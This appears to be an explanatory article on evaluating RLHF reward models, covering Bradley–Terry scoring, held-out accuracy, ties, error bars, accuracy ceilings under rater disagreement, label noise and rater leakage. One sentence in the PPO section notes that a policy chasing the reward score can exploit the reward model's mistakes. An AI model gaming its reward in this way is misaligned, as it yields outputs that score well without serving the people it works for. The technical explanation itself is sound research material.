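# What Held-Out Agreement on Preference Data Does and Does Not Tell Us About Reward Models

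## What does held-out accuracy measure?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of AI responses, then use its scores to train or steer a language model toward responses that people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Before using a reward model, developers usually check its held-out accuracy. They set aside some of the choices at random, train the model on the rest, and calculate the share of set-aside choices in which the model gives the higher score to the response the person chose.

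### From choices to scores

Preference data consists of pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a rater preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a single ranking yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs. The labels are opinions, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as judgements made under instructions and time pressure. It notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

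To turn choices into scores, most developers have used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given prompt x, at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is one half when the two scores are equal and moves closer to 0 or 1 as the gap between them widens.

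The reward model itself is normally an existing language model with its last layer swapped out. In place of the layer that predicts the next word, developers attach one that outputs a single number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in T} -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

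where T is the set of training pairs, |T| is their number, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 50 to every score for one prompt and nothing for another would not change it. A score of 3.1 therefore has no meaning on its own. A higher score means only that the raters who generated the data are more likely to prefer that response (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026, *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*).

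### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. A language model, called the policy, writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF paper, calls this "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) goes further and changes the policy. The algorithm draws a prompt, lets the policy respond, obtains a score from the reward model, and adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. It repeats this many times, about 256,000 in the case of InstructGPT. Leaving aside an optional term for ordinary text prediction, the InstructGPT team maximised the average of

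$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting policy gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the start. The penalty is there because a policy that chases the score without restraint can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

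Learned reward models are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, automatic checkers compare an answer with a known solution or run tests. For open-ended tasks, a judging model can grade a response against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a binary right answer. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage. In NVIDIA's fairly representative recipe, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), checkable tasks make up the primary stage of reinforcement learning, and RLHF follows as a separate stage to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. Learned reward models are still used where reference answers do not exist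 or cost too much to obtain, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

The form of reward models has changed too. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model partly on human preference data. This is a language model that writes out an assessment before giving a verdict. NVIDIA said it chose this type because it generalises better than Bradley–Terry models. Its successor in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) averages scores over several rubrics, and NVIDIA again collected new preference data for the RLHF training. Developers therefore still use preference pairs, and they can test a generative reward model on held-out pairs just as they would a Bradley–Terry model.

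### Counting correct pairs

Let S be a set of preference pairs that the developer kept out of training. Razin and colleagues define the accuracy of a reward model r on S as

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big] \Big)$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. A pair therefore counts for one point if the preferred response scores higher, half a point if the scores are equal, and nothing otherwise. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

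*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a question about what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. One response correctly says that it is acute and scalene, and another says that it is obtuse. Suppose that a rater prefers the first, and that a reward model scores them 1.8 and 0.6. The gap is 1.2, so the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater picks the first is σ(1.2), about 0.77. The pair adds 0.26 to the loss before averaging and counts as correct. If the scores had been 0.61 and 0.60, the probability would have been 0.5025 and the loss 0.69, close to that of a coin toss, but the pair would still have counted as correct. If the rater had mistakenly preferred the second response, the original scores would have produced a loss of 1.46 and the pair would have counted as incorrect, even though the reward model gave the right answer the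 higher score.

How ties are counted usually matters little for a model that outputs finely graded scores, but it can change the measured accuracy substantially. Conventions differ, and *Elephant in the Room* (2024), for example, counts a tie as an error. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal states to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, and tested it on 8,000 pairs. In 649 of them the two inputs were identical, so the classifier gave them the same score. This happened mostly because the software had cut off long conversations before the final reply, the only place where the two texts differed. The classifier's accuracy was 56.5% with ties counted as errors, 60.6% with half credit for ties, and 61.5% with the tied pairs left out.

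A separate and more common kind of tie occurs when a rater judges two responses to be about equally good. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT encouraged raters to mark such pairs as tied, and the team then dropped them. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with three-way preferences, reports ties in 29.4% of a set of human-judged conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. It also reports identical quality scores in 17.0% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 graded.

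Dropping ties probably makes the reward model look better than it is. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines Chatbot Arena votes and finds that ties are more common when people have little preference between two models (the correlation between tie rate and margin of victory is −0.575). The analysis covers pairs of models, but the same pattern probably holds for pairs of responses. Held-out accuracy computed without ties covers only pairs where some rater saw a difference, so it doesn't measure whether the reward model gives similar scores to responses that people consider equally good.

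### What a random split licenses

Preference data can be modeled as the output of a process that draws a prompt from some source, two responses from some group of policies, and a rater from some pool, then records the rater's choice. If the data is split at random, the test pairs come from the same process as the training pairs. Held-out accuracy then estimates the probability that the reward model will agree with a new label from the same raters on the same kinds of prompts and responses. If the developer used the test pairs to choose among candidate models, this estimate will tend to be too high, because part of the top candidate's lead will be due to luck.

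For InstructGPT, the same raters would mean those 40 or so contractors. The prompts were over 96% English and came largely from people trying out OpenAI's models in a web interface, and most of the responses came from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's split was stricter than a random one in that it kept each customer's prompts on one side. Showing that the reward model agrees with other people, on other prompts, or on a later policy's responses would require separate evidence. Because the target is a single label from a single rater, disagreement among raters keeps even the best possible model below 100% accuracy.

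The estimate also has sampling error. When each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(a(1−a)/N), where a is the accuracy and N is the number of pairs (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. An accuracy of 72% on 2,332 pairs has a standard error of 0.93 points, so the interval runs from about 70.2% to 73.8%.

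That calculation treats the pairs as independent draws, which preference pairs often are not. When 36 pairs come from one ranking of nine responses, a reward model that misjudges one response will get several of them wrong together. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping. If all 2,332 pairs in the example came from rankings of nine responses, there would be only about 65 rankings. In the extreme case where each ranking carried no more information than a single pair, the interval would widen to about plus or minus 11 points. Real data should fall well short of that extreme, but the plain formula is best read as a lower limit on the interval's width. Pairs that share a rater cause the same problem.

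### What the count leaves out

Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves held-out accuracy unchanged but raises the implied probability for the triangle pair from 0.77 to above 0.99999. Best-of-n selection would not change either, because the highest score is still the highest. PPO training would change, because in the expression above, scores ten times larger have the same effect as a penalty β ten times smaller. *LRHP* (2024), a paper on representing human preferences, notes more generally that reinforcement learning needs a useful margin between responses as well as a correct ordering. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* lists calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) and downstream behaviour alongside held-out accuracy as things to evaluate.

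Every pair also counts equally, so misranking two nearly equivalent phrasings lowers accuracy as much as ranking dangerous instructions above a refusal. Twenty errors of the second kind among 2,332 pairs would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is within the sampling error. A developer who cares about rare and serious failures has to look for them separately.

The test set contains only responses that some earlier policies wrote. Best-of-n with a large n selects unusual responses, and PPO moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of text that no rater has seen. Held-out accuracy does not measure how the reward model would score such text. Whether it still predicts the quality of the resulting policy is an empirical question.

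### What it is good for

Held-out accuracy is still useful for detecting broken training. The InstructGPT team first shuffled all their preference pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs and so drove several updates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that validation accuracy and loss improved greatly once the team put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. Training loss alone would have been a poor guide, since a model that memorises its training pairs has a low loss on them. Held-out accuracy also reveals corrupted labels. When Malik and colleagues deliberately flipped preferences in one of their training sets, the resulting reward models scored poorly.

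Held-out accuracy can also be used to compare training recipes, provided that the test data stay fixed. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with different starting models, datasets and settings. With one 8-billion-parameter starting model, their best results were 63.5 after training on one preference dataset, 66.7 on another and 68.2 on both together. Combining the two datasets helped with every starting model on which they compared all three options. Their test was a separate benchmark, scored mostly by accuracy at picking the one good response out of four, but the same reasoning applies to a held-out set. When comparing two models, Miller recommends working with the difference between their results on each pair, which removes the variation due to pairs that are easy or hard for both. Suppose two reward models reach 72% and 70% on the same 2,332 pairs. Treating the two figures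 as unrelated gives the two-point difference a margin of error of about 2.6 points. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's method reduces the margin to about 1.8 points, which makes the lead distinguishable from chance.

Finally, held-out data show when to stop training. The InstructGPT team found that more than one pass over the data led to an "obvious deterioration in the validation loss", and a single pass became common practice. But a single pass does not always seem to be best. Malik and colleagues list the best model for each of eighteen combinations of starting model and data, and eight of those models had trained for two passes. The right moment to stop appears to depend on the model and the data, so a developer can find it only by testing the reward model on pairs it has not seen.

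## How high can accuracy go when raters disagree?

Each held-out label is one rater's choice, so disagreement between raters puts a ceiling on the expected accuracy that any model could reach on those labels. This ceiling is usually higher than inter-rater agreement, the chance that two raters choose the same response, though the two are easy to confuse.

### The ceiling for one pair

Take one preference pair and let p be the share of the rater pool that prefers the first response. The developer draws one rater at random and records the choice. A reward model that scores the first response higher will match this label with probability p, and one that scores the second response higher will match it with probability 1 − p. The best any model can do is side with the majority, which succeeds with probability

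$$\max(p,\, 1-p)$$

Now suppose the developer draws two raters independently. They agree if both choose the first response or both choose the second, which happens with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

When 80% of raters prefer the same response (p = 0.8), the accuracy ceiling is 80%, and two randomly drawn raters agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. A model that always sides with the majority therefore predicts another rater's choice correctly 12 percentage points more often than a human rater does. It does better only because it never takes the minority side, while a randomly drawn rater does so a fifth of the time, so the gap doesn't show that its judgement is superhuman.

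The training loss has a floor for the same reason. A Bradley–Terry model that matches the true share of 0.8 has a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and an expected loss of 0.50, which is the lowest expected held-out loss possible on pairs like this one.

All of this assumes that the model's input does not reveal who the rater is. If the same fifth of raters consistently dissent, a model that could identify them, for instance from the prompts they wrote, could exceed 80%. This is a concern when the same raters appear in both training and test data.

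### What agreement says about the ceiling

A dataset contains many pairs with different values of p, and developers rarely know p for each. They often do know the average agreement A, measured on a sample of pairs that two or more people labelled. A bounds the ceiling but does not determine it.

For each pair, let m = |2p − 1| be the margin between the two sides. It is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous pool. The ceiling for the pair is then (1 + m)/2 and the agreement is (1 + m²)/2. Averaging over pairs, with C for the ceiling of the whole dataset and E for the average, gives

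$$C = \frac{1 + E[m]}{2}, \qquad A = \frac{1 + E[m^2]}{2}$$

Because m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so A cannot exceed C. And because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, E[m] is at most √E[m²], which equals √(2A − 1). Hence

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 63% allows a ceiling anywhere from 63% to 75.5%. Agreement of 73% allows 73% to about 84%.

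The lower end requires every pair to be either unanimous or evenly split. With 63% agreement, 26% of pairs are unanimous and 74% are evenly split. A model can get all of the unanimous pairs right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 63%. Siding with the majority gives it no advantage over an individual rater, because raters already agree on the unanimous pairs and the others have no majority. At the upper end, every pair has the same split, about 75.5 to 24.5, so siding with the majority helps on every pair.

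Real data will fall somewhere between these two cases. On data with 63% agreement, a held-out accuracy of 70% could be anywhere from five points below the ceiling to seven points above it. If it is above the ceiling, the developer should suspect leakage or luck.

The formula assumes the model can choose separately in each pair, but a reward model gives each response a single score, so its choices have to form a consistent ranking. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses. Two thirds of choices favour the first over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. The pair-by-pair ceiling is 67%, but every ranking goes against at least one of the three majorities, so no set of scores can do better than about 56%.

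### Estimating the ceiling from several votes

Collecting several votes on each pair narrows the range. The share of votes for a response is an unbiased estimate of p, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of raters, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes. But it does not give an unbiased estimate of max(p, 1 − p), because a few votes will produce a majority by chance even when the pool of raters is evenly split. If five raters each vote by tossing a coin, they split 3–2 in 62.5% of cases, 4–1 in 31.25% and 5–0 in 6.25%. The average majority share is 68.75%, although the true ceiling is 50%.

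This bias affects a recent dataset. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had two panels of five professional designers compare images from four text-to-image models on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Zhu and colleagues take the average majority share, 74.1%, as a ceiling, and describe it as the accuracy of a single rater against the majority of the other four. But that calculation leaves the rater's own vote in the majority. Taking it out, and giving half credit when the other four split 2–2, lowers the figure to about 60%. (For coin-tossing raters their table lists 62.5%, which is the frequency of 3–2 splits and not the average majority share.)

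A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as approaching the 74.1% ceiling. By the corrected figure, the model does about as well as an individual designer, though the comparison is loose because the two figures may be based on different majorities.

The vote splits also imply that two designers agree about 58% of the time. By the bounds above, the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice lies between 58% and 69%. It is probably nearer 69%, because the observed splits are close to what we would see if every pair had a 70–30 split in the wider pool. Five raters would then be unanimous on 17% of pairs, split 4–1 on 39% and split 3–2 on 44%. Cycles of the kind Dong and colleagues describe seem unlikely to lower the ceiling much here, because the designers' majority votes formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion,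 compared with 21% for random raters.

A cleaner approach is to estimate the ceiling from some raters and test on others. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this for emotion labels, using half of each item's annotators for the estimate and the other half for the test labels. Under this procedure, a classifier score that exceeds the ceiling by more than the confidence interval allows is a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked or that the two protocols differ, rather than evidence of superhuman performance.

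### How majority votes and filtering raise the figure

Many datasets replace individual votes with a majority vote, which raises the ceiling. With p = 0.8, the majority favours the more popular response 89.6% of the time with three raters and 94.2% with five. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) also finds that majority voting substantially reduces label errors when the error rate is small. Majority voting helps much less with contested pairs. With p = 0.55, five votes raise the ceiling only from 55% to 59%.

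An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless you know how many votes went into each test label. Zhu and colleagues suggest that any accuracy above 78% on TASTE probably indicates leakage or faulty labels. But if every pair had a 70–30 split, a perfect model would match the five-vote majority 84% of the time, so their threshold may be too low.

Training on majority votes also changes what the scores mean. If 80% of people prefer a response (p = 0.8), a Bradley–Terry model trained on single votes should learn a score gap of 1.39. Trained on five-vote majorities, it should learn a gap of about 2.79, as though 94% of people preferred the response. The ranking is the same, but the doubled gap affects PPO, which responds to the gap's size. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) finds that in general classification, too, majority-vote labels produce poorly calibrated predictors, and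 that training on all the labels improves calibration.

Removing contested pairs has a more drastic effect. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a 95–5 split and the other half 60–40. The ceiling is 77.5%, but it rises to 95% if the developer discards the second half. The accuracy of an unchanged reward model will probably rise too, but only because the test no longer includes the pairs that people disagree about most.

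### Published agreement figures

Published agreement figures may be raw percentages or corrected for chance, and may be calculated before or after labels are filtered or discussed. Both differences affect what the figures imply about the accuracy ceiling.

The usual correction for chance agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀), where A is the raw agreement and A₀ is the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common choices, A₀ is 50%, so κ = 2A − 1, and a raw agreement of 73% corresponds to a κ of 0.46.

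The figures below come from TASTE and several other sources. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites the agreement rate for InstructGPT. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) collected about 21,700 mostly Chinese prompts with ranked responses. Two annotators judged the responses to each prompt, then settled on a final ranking. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators with doctoral training rank long research reports. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's later data and how it was filtered.

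| Data | Figure | Measure | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (cited by Shen and colleagues) | 73% | Raw agreement | As collected |
| DMoERM (Quan) | 74% | Raw agreement | Apparently before discussion |
| TASTE (Zhu and colleagues) | 58% | Raw agreement, calculated from vote splits | Before filtering |
| DeepResearch RewardBench (Liu and colleagues) | 63% | Raw agreement on rankings | Before discussion |
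| DeepResearch RewardBench (Liu and colleagues) | About 85% | Raw agreement on rankings | After discussion |
| MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.268 | Chance-corrected (weighted κ) | Before filtering |
| HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.389 | Chance-corrected (weighted κ) | Before filtering |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | 0.878 | Chance-corrected (weighted κ) | After filtering |
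| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | 0.890 | Chance-corrected (weighted κ) | After filtering |

The 0.389 and 0.878 figures describe related but different labels, and the second follows severe filtering, so the rise does not show that NVIDIA's raters began to agree. The first figure covers differences between separate scores, and the second covers direct comparisons. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most with one another and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. This strongly favours agreement. If five raters chose between two options by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement from random choices. Wang and colleagues list this post-processing among the reasons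 for their high figure, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

The weighting also matters, because weighted κ penalises disagreements by the square of their distance on the scale. Two raters who slightly prefer opposite responses incur only a ninth of the penalty of two who strongly prefer opposite responses. Held-out accuracy treats both cases the same, as disagreements about which response is better, so a weighted κ of 0.89 can't go into the formula for the ceiling.

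Discussion causes a different problem, because the labels are no longer independent. The annotators for DeepResearch RewardBench talked through their differences and discarded cases they could not resolve. Their final labels may well be better, but 85% agreement after discussion doesn't show that a new annotator would agree 85% of the time. The initial 63% isn't directly comparable with the other figures either, since some of the rankings covered three or four reports, which gave annotators more ways to disagree.

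Agreement also depends on how developers ask the question. Quan had three annotators compare 100 pairs of creative texts directly, and another 100 after scoring qualities such as logic and readability. Agreement on the overall preference was higher for the second set of pairs.

### What random errors do to a comparison

So far p has simply been a share of raters. A common interpretation is that every pair has a right answer and that raters sometimes miss it. Suppose they do so at random with probability e, whatever the pair. A model with true accuracy a then matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

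$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

With 25% of labels flipped, a perfect model scores 75%, a model that is truly 90% accurate scores 70%, and one that is truly 80% accurate scores 65%. The flipped labels halve the gap between the last two models, from 10 points to 5. If the two accuracies are treated as independent, a developer would need about 100 test pairs with clean labels for the 10-point gap to exceed its margin of error, but about 670 pairs with noisy labels for the 5-point gap.

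Under the same model, the disagreement rate differs from the error rate. Quan cites agreement of 60% to 75% as typical and infers that at least 25% of labels are noise. But two raters who each err independently 15% of the time disagree in about a quarter of cases. If all disagreement came from random errors at a constant rate, agreement of 60% to 75% would imply that 15% to 28% of labels are wrong.

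Errors in the training labels do less damage. Shen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with four preference datasets and four base models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They flipped a growing share of the labels at random and measured the accuracy of the resulting reward models. With 30% flipped, fourteen of the sixteen combinations kept at least 88% of their best accuracy. They concluded that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong.

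Random flips at a rate below one half don't change which response is more popular. If raters prefer the first response with probability p = 0.8 and 30% of labels are flipped, that response still wins 62% of comparisons, so the best prediction stays the same. But the score gap that a Bradley–Terry model should learn falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Shen and colleagues likewise found that predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels, and most of this change would have been missed by measuring accuracy alone.

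Measuring the share of its best accuracy that a model keeps makes the models look somewhat more robust than they were, because guessing already yields 50%. Suppose a reward model's best accuracy is 70%. If it keeps 95% of that, its accuracy falls to 66.5%, a modest loss. The worst result in the experiment was 78.9%, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Keeping 78.9% of 70% leaves an accuracy of 55%, which wipes out about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

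### Is disagreement really noise?

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption behind this arithmetic on two datasets. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000, including pairs that NVIDIA had left out of the public release because of high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues counted preferences as diverging when annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

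They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Differences in length were the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and underspecified prompts to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators might miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes, so the shares overlap.

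This is good evidence that much disagreement reflects taste, but it doesn't measure precisely how much. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text and estimated how often each occurred from 50 examples per dataset. Their agreement with each other on the categories was moderate (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). Raters might also be inconsistent, preferring a short answer one day and a long one the next. Separating inconsistency from stable tastes would require asking the same raters to judge the same pairs twice.

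The ceiling formula holds whether the minority votes are mistakes or reflect different tastes, since a model that doesn't know the rater can do no better than side with the majority. But a score at the ceiling means something different in each case. Suppose a model scores 80% on pairs where raters split 80–20. If the minority votes are mistakes, the model has found every right answer. If they reflect different tastes, the model favours responses that a fifth of people like less, and more accurate labels would not help those people.

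Zhang and colleagues found that conventional reward models do not reliably give contested pairs smaller score gaps. They trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using either majority votes or all the individual votes, and also tested two larger public reward models. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. The conventional reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when they had trained on every vote. Even when most MultiPref annotators had called a pair a tie, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.79 when annotators agreed on a winner.

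A language model acting as a judge did no better at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones on MultiPref. It picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each response, so that it could represent a response that some people like and others don't. Its accuracy on MultiPref was 66.4%, almost the same as the 66.3% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes. But its AUROC for identifying where people disagree was 0.615, against 0.458 for the Bradley–Terry model. Held-out accuracy would give a developer no reason to choose between the two, although only the first identifies disagreement better than chance.

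Raters can also differ in ways that never affect which response they choose. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset in which participants from many countries scored responses from 0 to 100. Some used a narrow part of the scale, some used most of it, and some gave higher scores across the board. Raj modelled the score that rater j gives to a response as

$$s_j = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j$$

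where r is the reward model's score, αⱼ captures how much of the scale the rater uses and βⱼ the rater's general generosity. Because each rater supplied few scores, Raj pulled the individual estimates towards the average, more strongly where the data were thinner. The typical error in predicting a rater's score fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.58%. Most of the improvement came from the correction for generosity.

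Pair accuracy, however, stayed at exactly 68.34%, because the correction never changes which of two responses scores higher as long as αⱼ is positive. The Bradley–Terry loss, which depends on the size of the gap between the two scores, improved by 5.7%, mainly because of a minority of unusual raters. Differences in how people use a scale therefore don't necessarily lower the accuracy ceiling, and we can't tell from accuracy whether a reward model has accounted for them.

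Differences in how raters use a scale can still affect the labels when a dataset derives preferences from separate scores, as Zhang and colleagues did with HelpSteer2. A rater's generosity cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. But a rater who uses only the middle of a five-point scale will produce more ties and slight preferences than one with the same tastes who uses the whole scale. This could explain some of the difference between the 24% of diverging pairs in HelpSteer2 and the 39% in MultiPref, where annotators compared the responses directly.

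## Does the model learn the task or its raters?

A random split puts the same raters in both the training and held-out sets, so a reward model can raise its held-out accuracy by learning those raters' particular tastes. Published measurements suggest that this adds between zero and three percentage points when the model is trained on everyone's pooled labels. The effect can be much larger when the model is given information about the rater.

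### Four parts of a label

Let p be the probability that rater j, who belongs to pool k, prefers the first response in pair i. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model, we can write

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = t_i + g_{ki} + h_{ji}$$

Here tᵢ is the judgement of people in general, gₖᵢ is how far the pool's average differs from that judgement, and hⱼᵢ is how far this rater differs from the pool's average. The label is a random draw with probability p, so chance is the fourth part.

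A habit can belong to one rater, such as a fondness for bullet points. Habits shared across the pool come from recruitment and instructions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user when collecting training labels, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also describes a shared chat room where the team answered raters' questions. Raters who follow the same advice will share a habit even if they never see the same pair of responses.

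| Who labels the test pairs | Habits that raise accuracy | What a drop from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| The training raters (random split) | Pool and individual | – |
| New raters from the same pool (rater-disjoint split) | Pool only | Reliance on individual habits |
| A fresh pool | Only those both pools share | Reliance on pool habits |

A random split can show only whether the model has fitted accidental choices, since memorising them doesn't help it on new pairs. The other two comparisons work only if the new raters are as easy to predict as the old ones. A fresh pool of raters also tends to come with new prompts and instructions, so the last comparison is the one where the effect of the raters is hardest to isolate.

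### How habits leak without names

Reward models usually don't see who the rater is, but individual habits can still get in by two routes.

A small team of raters is rarely typical of people in general. Suppose half of people prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, and a developer hires five raters at random. By chance, the majority side will contain 68.75% of the team on average. A model that learns the majority's preference will therefore average 68.75% accuracy on pairs that differ only in length if the same team labels them, but 50% if new raters do. With 40 raters, the first figure falls to about 56%.

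The other way a model can learn its raters is from text that reveals who they are. If the model can identify from the prompt which of the five people is choosing, it can use that person's taste to predict their choices and reach 100% agreement on the same pairs, but still only 50% with new raters. Hiring more people helps only if it makes them harder to recognise. Raters who write their own prompts leave clues to their identity in their vocabulary, interests and formatting. InstructGPT's raters wrote some of the prompts, and Chatbot Arena's users write all of theirs.

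Assigned topics can have the same effect. If one rater handles every medical prompt, medical vocabulary identifies that rater. The model may learn to prefer cautious answers to medical questions, but the data aren't enough to determine whether caution suits the topic or is just that rater's preference. Distinguishing the two would require a second rater on the same topic.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much knowing a user's identity can improve prediction accuracy. Its model sorted news articles into 15 categories for a particular user, given six articles from that user's history. Always choosing the most common category was right 47.6% of the time. Choosing each user's most frequent answer in the training data, without reading the article, was right 67.5% of the time.

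They also trained a model with each user's history replaced by another person's, always the same person's. It reached 78.9% accuracy, close to the 79.4% with the correct histories. Restoring the correct histories at test time lowered its accuracy to 76.1%. The model may have used the borrowed history to identify the user, although it could also have learned from the history's content.

Romanova and colleagues then divided their 323 users into two groups and trained on one group at a time. Accuracy averaged 78.4% for users in the training data and 73.8% for the others. The advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's history fell from 3.2 points to 0.65, indistinguishable from zero. This shows that a test on users from the training data can overstate how well a model uses information about a person. The 4.6-point drop in accuracy is for a personalised classifier, so it is not an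 estimate for pooled reward models.

### Earlier tests on other language tasks

The best-known evidence for rater leakage predates modern reward models. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which crowd workers had written the test questions. Adding the worker's ID to the input raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs. A gain of 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA could have been chance.

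BERT could also recognise prolific workers from their writing. On CommonsenseQA, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific workers. On MNLI, it stayed below 0.5.

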